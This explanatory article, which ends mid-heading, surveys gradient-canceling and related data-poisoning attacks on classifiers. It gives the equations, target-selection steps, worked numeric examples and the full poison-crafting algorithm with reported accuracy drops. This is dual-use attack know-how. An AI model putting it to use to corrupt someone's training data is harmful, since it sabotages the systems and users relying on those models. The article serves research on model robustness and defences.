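# Gradient-canceling data poisoning: how it works, its constraints and its limits

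## What does it mean to poison training data by canceling a gradient?

Gradient canceling is a data-poisoning attack, which damages a machine-learning model by adding doctored examples to its training data. The attacker first picks a set of bad model weights, then crafts the extra examples so that training can settle at those weights. Training on the clean and doctored data together then tends to produce something close to the bad model, even though the attacker never touches the model itself. Lu, Kamath and Yu developed and named the method at the University of Waterloo in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). They describe it as a refinement of Koh, Steinhardt and Liang's earlier KKT attack, which they extended to any loss function, stronger target weights and a wider range of models.

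### Loss, gradient and the point where training stops

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, written w. A small classifier has a few thousand weights, and a modern image network has millions. The loss, ℓ(z; w), measures how badly the model with weights w does on one example z, which for a classifier is an input and its label. The loss is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong.

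The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a list of numbers, one per weight. Each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Together, the numbers form an arrow in the space of all possible weights. The arrow points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length is how fast the loss rises in that direction.

To reduce the loss, the training algorithm averages the gradients of many examples, moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats this thousands of times. The weights stop changing at a stationary point, where the average gradient is exactly zero. The goal of training is to find the weights with the lowest loss, which are at a stationary point. Some less desirable points are also stationary, such as saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

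At a stationary point, the average of the examples' gradients has to be zero, but the individual gradients don't. Lu and colleagues give a dataset of three examples, each a pair of numbers labeled plus or minus. The points (1, 1) and (−1, 1) are labeled plus, and (0, 1) is labeled minus. The model is logistic regression, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of "plus". Training settles at the weights (0, ln 2), roughly (0, 0.69). At those weights, the examples' gradients are (−1/3, −1/3), (1/3, −1/3) and (0, 2/3), which add up to zero.

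The gradients of clean examples already cancel one another at the end of ordinary training. The attack changes where in weight space the canceling happens.

### Three aims of poisoning

Data poisoning is any attack that works by corrupting a model's training data. Researchers usually classify these attacks by the attacker's goal, as Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) do in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify one specific test example, such as a particular photograph of a person. A backdoor attack makes it misclassify any input that contains a chosen pattern, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, while it classifies other inputs normally. An indiscriminate attack lowers overall accuracy on ordinary test data.

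Gradient canceling is a form of indiscriminate poisoning. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies this kind as "availability" poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, because a model that is wrong often enough is unusable. Indiscriminate poisoning is also the oldest kind in computer security. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues attacked spam filters by sending them spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate email. The filters learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate messages.

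Indiscriminate attacks have proved the hardest kind to carry out against neural networks. The attacker has to change thousands of predictions on test data they have never seen, rather than a single prediction, while the clean examples counteract the poisoned ones and far outnumber them. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) calls the problem strictly more challenging than the other two, and notes that researchers have struggled even to build attacks that lower accuracy by more percentage points than the percentage of data they corrupt. An earlier attack by Lu, Kamath and Yu added three poisoned examples for every hundred clean ones. It lowered the accuracy of a small convolutional network by 1.11 percentage points on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and that of a larger network by 5.54 points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

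### What the attacker can do and knows

In the standard setting, the attacker can add examples but cannot delete or alter the clean ones. This fits how many developers gather data, because an attacker can submit examples to a dataset that accepts contributions or post them on the web, where a scraper may collect them.

Restricting the attacker to adding examples makes little difference. Lu and colleagues also tried replacing randomly chosen clean examples with poisoned ones. On MNIST, with a 3% budget, replacing examples instead of adding them increased the accuracy drop from 22.97 to 23.10 points for logistic regression, and from 6.10 to 6.35 and from 9.55 to 9.62 for two neural networks. An attacker who removed the most useful clean examples instead of random ones would presumably gain more, but would also need access to the victim's storage.

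Poisoned examples usually keep plausible labels. In their experiments, Lu and colleagues start from randomly chosen clean examples and change only the inputs, not the labels. They call this a "clean label" attack, meaning that the examples are not visibly mislabelled. NIST uses the term to mean that the attacker controls the examples but not the labels. Its example is malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus software assigns the label. Under either definition, a poisoned example can still look suspicious. If nothing limits the changes to the input, a picture labelled "dog" can become coloured noise and keep its label.

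The attacker's problem therefore includes an admissible set, Γ, of allowed poisoned datasets. Γ might contain only images with valid pixel values, or only images close to real ones. The choice of Γ strongly affects the results. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* found that gradient canceling lowered the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point in one CIFAR-10 test that confined the poison to valid pixel values.

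The attacker also knows the model's architecture, the training procedure and the clean training data. Security researchers call this a white-box attack. Lu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that assuming such knowledge may not be realistic. NIST defends white-box studies on the grounds that they test a system against the worst case, which makes them more useful for judging how much damage is possible than for predicting what an attacker without inside knowledge will achieve.

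### Counting the poison

Two numbers describe how much poison there is, and they are easy to mix up. The poisoning ratio, ε_d, is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The poisoned share, λ, is the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the whole mixed set. They are related by

λ = ε_d / (1 + ε_d), or the other way round, ε_d = λ / (1 − λ).

If an attacker adds 300 poisoned examples to 10,000 clean ones, the ratio ε_d is 300/10,000, or 0.03, and the share λ is 300/10,300, or about 0.029.

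| Poisoned examples added to 10,000 clean | ε_d | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.03 | 0.029 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.091 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The difference between ε_d and λ hardly matters at small budgets, but it does at large ones. When ε_d = 1, half of the mixed set is still clean. Total replacement corresponds to λ = 1 and an infinite ε_d. Some related attacks assume that much control, but work on indiscriminate poisoning more often assumes something like ε_d = 0.03.

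Papers also differ in whether they report the poison budget as a share of the whole training set or as a ratio of poisoned to clean data. The CIFAR-10 test with valid pixels replaced 1,000 of 40,000 training images, and its reported budget of 2.5% is the share. The ratio is 1,000 to 39,000, or about 2.6%.

### The balance

Write μ for the clean data and ν for the poisoned data. The clean gradient, g(μ), is the average gradient over the clean data, and the poison gradient, g(ν), is the average over the poisoned data. Both are taken at the same place, the target parameters w, which are the bad weights that the attacker wants retraining to produce. (The attacker usually finds them by taking a properly trained model and damaging its weights directly.)

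Over the mixed dataset the average gradient is (1 − λ) g(μ) + λ g(ν). The attacker wants this to be zero. Dividing by 1 − λ gives the equation on which the whole method rests:

g(μ) + ε_d g(ν) = 0 at w.

The poison gradient, multiplied by the poisoning ratio ε_d, must be equal and opposite to the clean gradient. Lu and colleagues (2024) write the same condition without ε_d because their ν represents the poison with its size already included.

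Gradient canceling makes the total gradient of the clean and poisoned data zero at the target parameters w. The attacker cannot change the clean data's gradient, g(μ), because the clean data and w are both fixed. That gradient is usually not small, since w is a bad model for the clean data and nearby weights would fit them better. If someone removed the poison and resumed training from w, the first step would move the parameters away from w.

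Suppose the clean gradient at w is an arrow of length 2 pointing east, and the attacker can add one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. The poison gradient then has to point due west with a length of 20, since 2 − 0.1 × 20 = 0. If the ratio of poisoned to clean examples were 0.03, the length would have to be about 67, and if the ratio were 1, a length of 2 would be enough. The clean gradient is the same in each case, but with fewer poisoned examples, each one needs a larger gradient to cancel it.

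Canceling a gradient is harder in a real network than in the east-west example, because the clean and poisoned gradients have to cancel in every coordinate, and there may be millions. But only the average gradient of the poisoned examples has to do this, so their individual gradients can point in quite different directions.

A similar idea appeared before gradient canceling had its name. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), a study of defences, argued that indiscriminate attacks in general should produce poison gradients that point almost exactly opposite to the clean gradients and have much larger magnitudes.

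The three-example dataset shows how the extra length affects the poisoned inputs. Suppose the target is (0, 0.35), half the weights that clean training reaches. This target is harmless, since it gives the same predictions with less confidence, but it keeps the arithmetic short. The three clean gradients there add up to about (0, −0.24), so the poison has to supply (0, +0.24). One added example at (0, −0.45) with a plus label supplies this. If each clean example is repeated ten times, a single poisoned example has to be at about (0, −3.2). With a hundred repeats it has to be near (0, −24), while no clean example has a coordinate larger than 1 in size. Lu and colleagues show that, for targets of this sort, the distance grows roughly as 1/ε_d.

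A lone point at −24 among points at 1 is easy to spot. The toy case is also easier for the attacker than poisoning images, because its inputs can be as large as necessary, whereas pixel values are bounded. The attacker can even change the second input number, which in the original example is a constant 1 standing in for the model's bias term. For some targets, no input of any size has a large enough gradient in the required direction, so a small budget fails whichever poison points the attacker chooses.

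### Why aim at a stationary point

The attacker wants poison that makes the retrained model as inaccurate as possible. Finding it directly is a nested problem, because judging any candidate set of poisoned examples requires working out what model would result from training on it, and every small change to the poison changes that model. Gradient canceling avoids the inner problem by fixing the resulting model's parameters, w, in advance. The attacker can then check a candidate without retraining, by computing two average gradients and adding them, and adjust the inputs step by step to bring the sum closer to zero.

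For logistic regression, as in the toy case, a stationary point is a minimum and retraining will find it. The loss of a neural network has many stationary points, so a zero gradient at w guarantees only that training would stay there if it arrived exactly. The point w may not be a minimum, and a run starting from random weights may not come anywhere near it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the zero-gradient condition is a relaxation of true optimality, and mention that one could add requirements on curvature or stability. In practice, the total gradient also only gets close to zero. They therefore measure accuracy after retraining each model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data together, which tests whether the poison works on a model that did not start at w.

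## How does the attacker choose the model that retraining should produce?

The attacker first chooses target parameters w, at which the poison will cancel the gradient. These parameters should give a very inaccurate model, but retraining must also be able to reach them with a small amount of poison, and the worst models tend to be the hardest to reach. Many earlier attacks used no target and searched directly for the most damaging poison.

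### The nested problem

The direct version of the attacker's problem is

maximise L(test; w\*) over all ν in Γ, where w\* is the w that minimises (1 − λ) L(μ; w) + λ L(ν; w).

Here L is the average loss on a dataset. This is a bilevel optimisation problem. The victim solves the inner problem by training on the mixed data, and the attacker solves the outer one by choosing poison that makes the trained weights, w\*, do badly on test data. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) describes this as a Stackelberg game, an economic model in which a leader (here the attacker) moves first and a follower (the victim) makes the best response. The paper's attacker has no access to the test data, so it holds out 30% of the clean training data as a validation set and maximises the loss on that instead.

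The attacker can't solve the outer problem by plain gradient ascent, which would adjust each poisoned pixel in the direction that increases the test loss. The test loss depends only on the test examples and the weights, so with the weights held fixed, its derivative with respect to any poisoned pixel is exactly zero.

A poisoned pixel matters only because it changes the weights that training produces. By the chain rule, the effect of a poisoned input x on the test loss is

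∂L/∂x = (∂L/∂w\*) · (∂w\*/∂x).

The factor ∂L/∂w\* is the average gradient over the test examples. The factor ∂w\*/∂x is harder to compute because it measures how the result of the whole training run would change if x changed slightly.

### Differentiating through training

There is a formula for ∂w\*/∂x that avoids retraining. At the end of training, the total gradient is zero. If x changes slightly, the gradient at the old weights is no longer zero, and the weights have to move until it is zero again. How far they move depends on the curvature of the training loss, which the Hessian H describes. H is the matrix of second derivatives, and it gives the change in the gradient for any small change in the weights. Requiring the two changes to cancel gives

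∂w\*/∂x = −(1/N) H⁻¹ · ∂²ℓ(x; w\*)/∂w∂x,

where N is the number of training examples.

The formula is easy to check on a model with a single parameter w, where the loss on a data point x is ½(w − x)². Training sets w to the average of the data. H is 1 and the mixed derivative is −1, so the formula gives 1/N. This is correct because raising one of N numbers by 1 raises their average by 1/N.

The influence attack in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) uses this formula. It retrains the model, computes the derivative for each poisoned input, moves the inputs a step, returns them to the admissible set and repeats. For a model with a million weights, H has a trillion entries and is too large to invert. The attack instead uses conjugate gradient, which finds the product of H⁻¹ and one particular vector by repeatedly multiplying vectors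 by H. Automatic differentiation can do those multiplications without constructing H.

The influence attack is still slow, because every step changes the model and requires a new solution. It is also a local search, so it can get stuck at poison that no small change improves, even when much better poison exists.

The back-gradient attack instead differentiates backwards through a limited number of training steps. Lu and colleagues ran it against three MNIST classifiers with three poisoned examples per hundred clean ones. The attack took 27 hours for logistic regression and 2,153 hours (about 90 days) for a small convolutional network. It lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.09 percentage points.

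Their own method, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), alternates between the two players. The attacker takes a step along the total derivative,

−∇_wν f · H⁻¹ · ∇_w L,

where f is the training loss on the mixed data and L is the validation loss. This contains the same factors as the influence formula. The model then takes some ordinary training steps, 20 by default, and the attacker moves again. The model therefore follows the poison as it changes, and the attacker does not have to wait for a full training run before each move.

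In TGDA, the attacker trains a second network that receives clean images with their labels and outputs poisoned versions. The attacker updates only that network's weights instead of optimising each poisoned image separately, so the running time doesn't grow with the number of poisoned examples. The attack took 75 hours against the small convolutional network. Against a larger network on CIFAR-10, it took 162 hours with the work split across eight GPUs.

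TGDA depends heavily on anticipating retraining. Without the model's training steps between the attacker's moves, the attack lowered logistic regression's accuracy by only 0.05 points, compared with 2.79 points when those steps were included. Even with them, TGDA does modest damage for the amount of computation it requires.

### Fixing the answer in advance

Koh and colleagues avoided the nested problem by choosing the final weights first. They call these weights decoy parameters and the method the KKT attack, after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions that the solution of an optimisation problem must satisfy. Here the condition is that the total gradient is zero at the decoy parameters, so the attack minimises the squared length of that gradient. Gradient canceling, a later method, also chooses the weights first and uses the same objective.

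The setting was simpler than the one in which researchers now use gradient canceling. The models were two-class linear classifiers, mainly support vector machines (SVMs), which separate the classes with a flat boundary and penalise examples that are on the wrong side of it or too close to it. An SVM's training loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, and with the regularisation used here, a penalty on large weights, its only stationary point is the minimum. If the gradients cancel exactly at the decoy parameters, retraining to convergence will therefore produce those parameters.

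Koh and colleagues also proved that an attack on a binary SVM or logistic regression needs only two distinct poisoned points, one per class. For the SVM, the loss is max(0, 1 − y wᵀx), where y is +1 or −1. An example that incurs a penalty has gradient −yx, and any other example has gradient zero. The gradients of five penalised positive examples therefore add up to minus the sum of their inputs. The average of those inputs is also penalised, so five copies of it have the same total gradient. The average is also admissible if the admissible inputs of each class form a convex set, meaning that the set contains every point on the line between any two of its members.

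The proof takes more work for logistic regression because the length of the gradient also depends on the model's confidence, but the conclusion is the same. The theorem limits the number of distinct points, not the number of examples. An attack that needs 300 poisoned examples may still need all 300, but they can be copies of two points.

The attacker therefore only has to find two inputs and decide how to divide the budget between them. For an SVM, once the division is fixed, the problem is convex and a standard solver finds the best answer. Koh and colleagues tried seven divisions for each set of decoy parameters. The method becomes impractical with more classes, because a k-class SVM can require k(k − 1) distinct points. Classifying ten digits can require 90 points, far too many for a grid search over how to divide the budget.

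### Where decoy parameters come from

Good decoy parameters have a high error on test data but a low loss on the clean training data. The training loss must be low because a small amount of poison has to make the decoy the best fit to the whole mixed dataset. If the decoy fits the clean examples badly, other weights will probably fit the mixture better, and training will produce those instead.

Koh and colleagues make decoys by training on the clean data plus several copies each of some test examples with flipped labels. They select these examples according to their loss under the clean model. This requires the attacker to know the test set, which is a strong assumption. Varying the selection cutoff and the number of copies gave 99 candidates on Enron, a set of emails labelled as spam or legitimate. They dropped every candidate that had both a lower test error and a higher training loss than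 some other candidate, and the attack tried all 48 that remained.

The paper's abstract reports that adding 3% poisoned data increased test error from 3% to 24% on Enron, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative. A third attack, min-max, produced those results. The KKT attack was almost as effective and much faster.

| Attack | Enron test error | IMDB test error | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
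|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 2.9% | 11.9% | |
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The error given for each attack is the lowest it achieved against five defences that filter out suspicious training examples. The influence attack used a GPU, but the KKT attack did not.

The min-max attack replaces the test loss with the training loss, so that the attacker and the victim optimize the same function. It then repeatedly adds the admissible example with the highest loss under the current model. Decoy parameters are important here too, because the attack considers only examples with a low loss under them. Without that restriction, a defence that removes high-loss examples held the error on Enron to 10.0%.

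Using the training loss as the attacker's objective does not work on neural networks. When Lu and colleagues tried it on MNIST, the accuracy of a convolutional network rose by 0.42 points.

Koh and colleagues also noticed that an attack could succeed without reaching its decoy. Aiming for a very bad but unreachable model sometimes did more damage than exactly reaching a moderately bad one.

### Adding one point at a time

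The KKT attack has no guarantee that a given budget is large enough, and the attacker has to fix the number of poisoned points before starting. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, address both problems by building the poison step by step. Their algorithm repeats three operations:

1. Train a model on the clean data plus the poison so far.
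2. Find the example for which this model's loss exceeds the target's loss by the most.
3. Add that example to the poison.

The target fits the chosen example well and the current model fits it badly, so training on it moves the current model towards the target. The largest loss difference found in step 2 also measures the distance between the two models. When it is close to zero, the current model does not do much worse than the target on any possible input.

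Suya and colleagues proved that after T poisoned points this distance is at most

[α(T) + L(w; μ) − L(w_c; μ)] / (γT),

where w is the target, w_c is the cleanly trained model, L is here the total loss over the clean data, and γ is a constant for the given target and task. Under suitable conditions, such as a convex loss with bounded slope and a strongly convex regulariser, α(T) grows only like log T. The distance then shrinks to zero as T increases, for any target that training on some dataset could produce.

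The guarantee applies only as the amount of poison grows without limit, so the attack may still fail at 3%. In one experiment, the clean data were 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7, and the target was an SVM with an error of about 15%. The algorithm needed 6,192 poisoned points to get close to that target, a poisoning ratio of 0.48. A target with an error of about 5% needed 1,737 points, a ratio of 0.13. The bound also implies that targets that fit the clean data better need fewer poisoned points, because L(w; μ) − L(w_c; μ) is smaller for them.

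They also derived a minimum number of points. Leaving out regularisation, for any rival model θ the attacker needs at least

[L(w; μ) − L(θ; μ)] / max over x, y of [ℓ(θ; x, y) − ℓ(w; x, y)]

poisoned points. The numerator is the rival's advantage over the target on the clean data, and the denominator is the most that one poisoned example can do to offset it. With fewer points than that, the rival has a lower total loss and training will not settle on the target. For the 15% SVM target, the best bound they found was 4,904 points, so the algorithm used about a quarter more than the minimum they could prove.

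On SVMs, Suya and colleagues' attack and the KKT attack lowered accuracy by similar amounts. On logistic regression, the KKT attack largely failed because its objective stops being convex. With 3,907 poisoned points and a target accuracy of 84.5% on the two digits, the KKT attack left accuracy at 97.1%, while Suya and colleagues' attack lowered it to 87.1%. The disadvantage of their attack is that it has to train a model for every point added. The proof depends on convexity, so it does not cover neural networks.

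### Damaging the weights directly

Neural networks also need a different source of targets. Suya and colleagues took theirs from Koh and colleagues' label-flipping method, but flipped labels barely reduce a neural network's accuracy, so the method doesn't produce a network bad enough to be a useful target. When Lu and colleagues added as many mislabelled examples as there were clean ones, two MNIST networks lost only 0.10 and 0.07 points of accuracy.

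Gradient canceling takes its targets from parameter corruption, which changes a trained model's weights directly. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, developed the gradient-based version, GradPC, to measure how well networks withstand small errors in their weights, such as those from failing hardware. They look for the change a, of a fixed size ε, that increases the loss the most. For a small change, the increase is approximately a · g, where g is the gradient of the loss at the trained weights. The best choice is therefore

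a = ε g / ‖g‖

if size means the ordinary length of the arrow. If the limit applies to each weight separately, every weight moves by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Either way, the attacker needs only one gradient and no search. The formula requires g to be nonzero, which it usually is in practice because training stops slightly short of an exact stationary point.

Sun and colleagues allowed each weight of an image classifier to change by 0.001. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell from 72.5% to 22.2%. Random changes of the same size made almost no difference. In a space with millions of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so moving along it barely changes the loss.

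The attacker corrupts their own copy of the clean model and uses the result as the target w. In the gradient-canceling paper, Lu and colleagues limit the size of the change, relative to the original weights, to ε_w. With ε_w = 1, the change can be as large as the original weights. At that size, GradPC reduced the accuracy of logistic regression on MNIST from 92.35% to 21.48%.

They also tested random corruption, and the comparison is surprising. The table gives accuracy drops on MNIST in percentage points.

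| Model | GradPC, ε_w = 0.1 | Random, ε_w = 0.1 | GradPC, ε_w = 1 | Random, ε_w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.63 | 11.11 | 70.87 | 67.69 |
| Fully connected network | 0.99 | 15.37 | 66.90 | 65.27 |
| Convolutional network | 0.44 | 27.13 | 86.15 | 79.87 |

At ε_w = 1, a random change does nearly as much damage as GradPC, and at ε_w = 0.1 it does far more. Sun and colleagues found the reverse on larger networks. On MNIST, at least, the strongest targets seem to perform badly mainly because the weights change so much, with the gradient direction adding little.

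A large change to the weights does not always do much harm. TGDA's poison moved the logistic-regression weights by 2.45 times their original size but lowered accuracy by only 2.79 points. The poisoned weights came from training on mostly clean data, which presumably ruled out the most harmful directions. GradPC doesn't have this restriction, so it can produce much worse models, including some that training could not reach with only a small amount of poison.

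### Choosing among the candidates

The attacker therefore has to balance damage against reachability. Lu and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Run GradPC with several values of ε_w to get a list of candidate targets.
2. Compute each candidate's reachability threshold τ, and discard those that would need more poison than the budget allows.
3. Run gradient canceling on each remaining candidate, with a budget close to its threshold, and keep those for which the final loss is less than a tenth of the initial loss.
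4. From those, pick the target with the largest accuracy drop on validation data.

The loss in step 3 is half the squared length of the total gradient, so a tenfold fall in the loss shortens the gradient only by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. A target can therefore pass the test with almost a third of the original gradient's length remaining. Passing indicates that canceling is making good progress, but w may not be a stationary point.

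The published attacks did not strictly follow step 2 at small budgets. The logistic-regression target has a threshold of 1.15, and the targets for the two MNIST networks have thresholds of 2.48 and 0.98, so the rule would have discarded all three at ε_d = 0.03. Lu and colleagues used these targets anyway, and logistic regression lost 22.97 points. Poison that cannot make training produce a very bad model can still move the result toward it, which fits Koh and colleagues' observation about overambitious decoys.

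The target can also come from an attack other than GradPC. Lu and colleagues also used models that TGDA had poisoned with one poisoned example for every clean one. With the same budget, gradient canceling did almost as much damage as TGDA to the convolutional network (a drop of 4.68 points against 4.76), but less to logistic regression (5.53 against 8.97).

The procedure also leaves out an easy improvement, which is to scale down the target's weights. Halving all the weights of a linear classifier, as in the three-example dataset, makes the target easier to reach without changing its predictions. For the logistic-regression target, halving w lowered the threshold from 1.15 to 0.54. With ε_d = 0.03, the accuracy drop after retraining rose from 22.97 to 44.11 points. The drop increased less for the neural networks, from 6.10 to 9.29 points for the fully connected one and from 9.55 to 12.03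 for the convolutional one. Lu and colleagues leave further study of scaling to future work, so their main results probably understate what gradient canceling can do with well-chosen targets.

With equal amounts of clean and poisoned data, the halved target produced a drop of 79.55 points, more than the 70.87 points that the target itself loses. The retrained model was worse than the target, so retraining did not produce the model the attacker had aimed for.

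## How are the poisoned inputs computed?

Once the attacker has fixed the target parameters w, the poisoned inputs are the only unknowns. The attacker finds them by gradient descent, which normally trains the model by updating its weights. Here, the attacker keeps the weights fixed at w and updates the poisoned inputs instead.

### The objective

The poison has to satisfy g(μ) + ε_d g(ν) = 0 at w. Call the left-hand side the residual, r. It has one coordinate per weight, and Lu, Kamath and Yu turn this long list into a single number to minimise:

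minimise ½‖g(μ) + ε_d g(ν)‖² over ν in Γ.

The squared length ‖r‖² is the sum of the squared coordinates of r, so it is zero only if every coordinate is zero. The admissible poison that minimises the objective therefore balances the clean gradient exactly if any admissible poison can, and otherwise leaves the smallest possible imbalance. The factor ½ only simplifies the derivative, and Lu and colleagues note that other measures of the residual's size would also work.

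Comparing the number of equations (one per weight) with the number of unknowns (one per poisoned pixel value) gives a rough idea of when the attacker can cancel the gradient exactly. Logistic regression on MNIST has about 7,850 weights, and 300 poisoned images have 235,200 pixels to adjust, so the attacker has plenty of freedom. ResNet-18, which Lu and colleagues attack on CIFAR-10, has about 11 million weights. Their training set has 35,000 images, so a 3% budget is 1,050 images with about 3.2 million pixel values in total. With fewer unknowns than equations, the attacker generally can't cancel the gradient exactly, even with no limit on the pixel values.

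### A regression small enough to solve by hand

As an example, suppose a model with one weight w predicts y as wx, with loss ½(y − wx)². Its gradient on an example (x, y) is (wx − y)x. The clean data are 100 points, half at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), so clean training gives w = 1. The attacker wants w = −1, which gives every prediction the wrong sign.

At w = −1, the point (1, 1) has gradient (−1 − 1) · 1 = −2, and (−1, −1) has gradient (1 + 1) · (−1) = −2. The clean gradient g(μ) is therefore −2. With ten poisoned points, ε_d is 0.1 and the poison gradient has to be 20. The point x = 4, y = −9 has this gradient, since (−4 + 9) · 4 = 20.

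Least-squares regression has an exact solution, the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², so it is easy to check what retraining would do. The clean points contribute 100 to each sum. Ten copies of (4, −9) contribute −360 to the first and 160 to the second, and

w = (100 − 360) / (100 + 160) = −1.

With 100 poisoned points, ε_d is 1 and each point needs a gradient of 2. The much milder point (1, −3) has this gradient, and retraining again gives (100 − 300)/(100 + 100) = −1. A single poisoned point also works if it is extreme enough. The point (10, −30) has gradient 200, and retraining with it gives (100 − 300)/(100 + 100) = −1.

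Lu and colleagues prove that this holds for least-squares regression in general. An attacker who can choose both x and y without limits can reach any target with any positive amount of poison. When they ran gradient canceling on a small synthetic regression dataset, it produced the target at every poison ratio they tried, and the poisoned points moved closer to the clean data as the ratio increased. For classifiers, however, many targets require a minimum ratio of poison.

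### Convex over distributions, but not over points

In a convex problem, any point that no small change can improve is a best solution. The gradient-canceling objective is convex if the unknown is the distribution ν, which is how much weight the poison puts on each possible example. Mixing two poisoned datasets half and half averages their gradients, so the residual is linear in ν and its squared length is convex. The set Γ of admissible distributions must also be convex, meaning that any mixture of two admissible distributions is admissible.

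However, an attacker has to submit a fixed number of examples. Lu and colleagues therefore give nε_d poisoned points equal weight, where n is the number of clean examples, and optimise only their positions. In this form the problem is generally not convex.

The regression shows why. With y = −9 and ε_d = 0.1 still, both x = 4 and x = 5 solve the problem, because (−5 + 9) · 5 is also 20. A mixture of the two solutions, with five poisoned points at x = 4 and five at x = 5, cancels the clean gradient exactly. Putting all ten points halfway between, at x = 4.5, doesn't cancel it, because the gradient is 20.25 instead of 20. The problem of choosing x is therefore not convex, since the midpoint of two exact solutions to a convex problem is also an exact solution.

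The error there is tiny, but a search over positions can also get stuck completely. A poisoned point at (0, 0) has zero gradient, and moving it slightly in any direction leaves its gradient at zero to first order, so gradient descent would never move it, even though good solutions exist.

Support vector machines are an exception, but only while the poisoned examples incur a penalty. Koh and colleagues therefore add constraints to the KKT attack that keep both of its poisoned examples in the region where they incur this penalty.

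When gradient canceling stops at a nonzero residual, either no suitable poison exists or the search missed it. A reviewer of the gradient-canceling paper objected that the first draft treated such failures as evidence of impossibility. In their published reply, *ICML 2023 rebuttal* (2023), Lu and colleagues accepted that the attack may not be perfectly optimised and changed the claim to say that a failure indicates that more poison "may be necessary".

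### The algorithm

The attack takes w, ε_d, the clean data and a step size, and proceeds as follows:

1. Copy nε_d randomly chosen clean examples to serve as the starting poison.
2. Compute the clean gradient g(μ) at w.
3. Compute the poison gradient g(ν) at w, and from it the residual r.
4. Move each poisoned input a small step in the direction that reduces ½‖r‖².
5. Project the inputs onto the admissible set, by replacing any inadmissible input with the nearest admissible one.
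6. Go back to step 3.

Step 2 happens only once, because the clean gradient never changes. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the projection in step 5 sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

The poison starts as a random sample of clean examples, so its average gradient is roughly the same as the clean set's and adds to it instead of canceling it. The residual therefore starts at about (1 + ε_d) g(μ), which is larger than it would be with no poison. In the regression with ten poisoned points, the poison gradient starts at −2 and has to reach +20.

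Lu and colleagues ran 1,000 epochs in every experiment. They used gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and a step size that started at 0.5 and shrank on a fixed schedule. Lu's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild*, presents the same algorithm.

### The update

The poison gradient is an average over nε_d points, and the objective multiplies it by ε_d. Each poisoned point z_j therefore adds (1/n) ∇_w ℓ(z_j; w) to the residual. By the chain rule, the derivative of ½‖r‖² with respect to that point is

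(1/n) · ∇_z∇_w ℓ(z_j; w) · r.

The middle factor is the mixed second derivative, which also appears in the influence attack. It measures how the point's gradient changes when its input changes slightly. Multiplying it by r gives the direction that increases the imbalance fastest, so the attacker moves the point in the opposite direction.

In the regression, a poisoned point's gradient at w = −1 is −x² − xy. Its rate of change is −2x − y in x and −x in y, which gives 3 and 1 at the clean point (−1, −1). The residual starts at −2 + 0.1 · (−2) = −2.2, so the derivatives with respect to x and y are 3 · (−2.2)/100 = −0.066 and 1 · (−2.2)/100 = −0.022. A step of size 1 moves the point to (−0.934, −0.978), and its gradient rises from −2 to about −1.79.

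If the attacker continues with small steps, the point crosses x = 0 and ends near (3.8, −9.1), close to the hand-picked solution. Poisoned points that start at (1, 1) end at the mirror image, (−3.8, 9.1), which has the same gradient.

### What an update costs

For a network with a million weights and an image of 784 pixels, the mixed second derivative is a matrix with 784 million entries, and each poisoned image has its own. But the attacker needs only the product of this matrix with r, and can compute that without building the matrix.

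The attack treats r as a constant and computes a single number, s = r · ∇_w ℓ(z; w), whose derivative with respect to z is the required product. Computing s takes one ordinary gradient calculation, and automatic differentiation then differentiates s with respect to all the pixels at once.

Automatic differentiation breaks a computation into elementary operations with known derivatives. It runs the computation forwards, stores the intermediate results, and then applies the chain rule backwards through them. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* explains that differentiating a single-output function this way takes only a small constant factor more time than computing the function, however many inputs it has. The function here is itself made from a gradient, so an update takes a small multiple of the time needed to compute an ordinary gradient. Lu and colleagues describe the two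 times as essentially the same.

Each round also processes only the poisoned examples. At a poisoned-to-clean ratio of 0.03, a thousand rounds process as many examples as 30 passes over the clean data. Even with the extra differentiation, the total computation is comparable to training an ordinary small network.

Gradient canceling saves memory and time by fixing w, so it only differentiates at one set of weights. The same tool can differentiate through a whole training run, but it then has to store the intermediate results of every training step. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* puts the storage needed to do this directly at terabytes, even for training on MNIST. Gradient canceling also doesn't need the inverse Hessian that makes the influence attack slow.

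The update will still barely move a starting example at first if the target model classifies it correctly with high confidence. A classifier's gradient on an example shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident in the correct label, and so does the mixed derivative.

### Why the labels stay fixed

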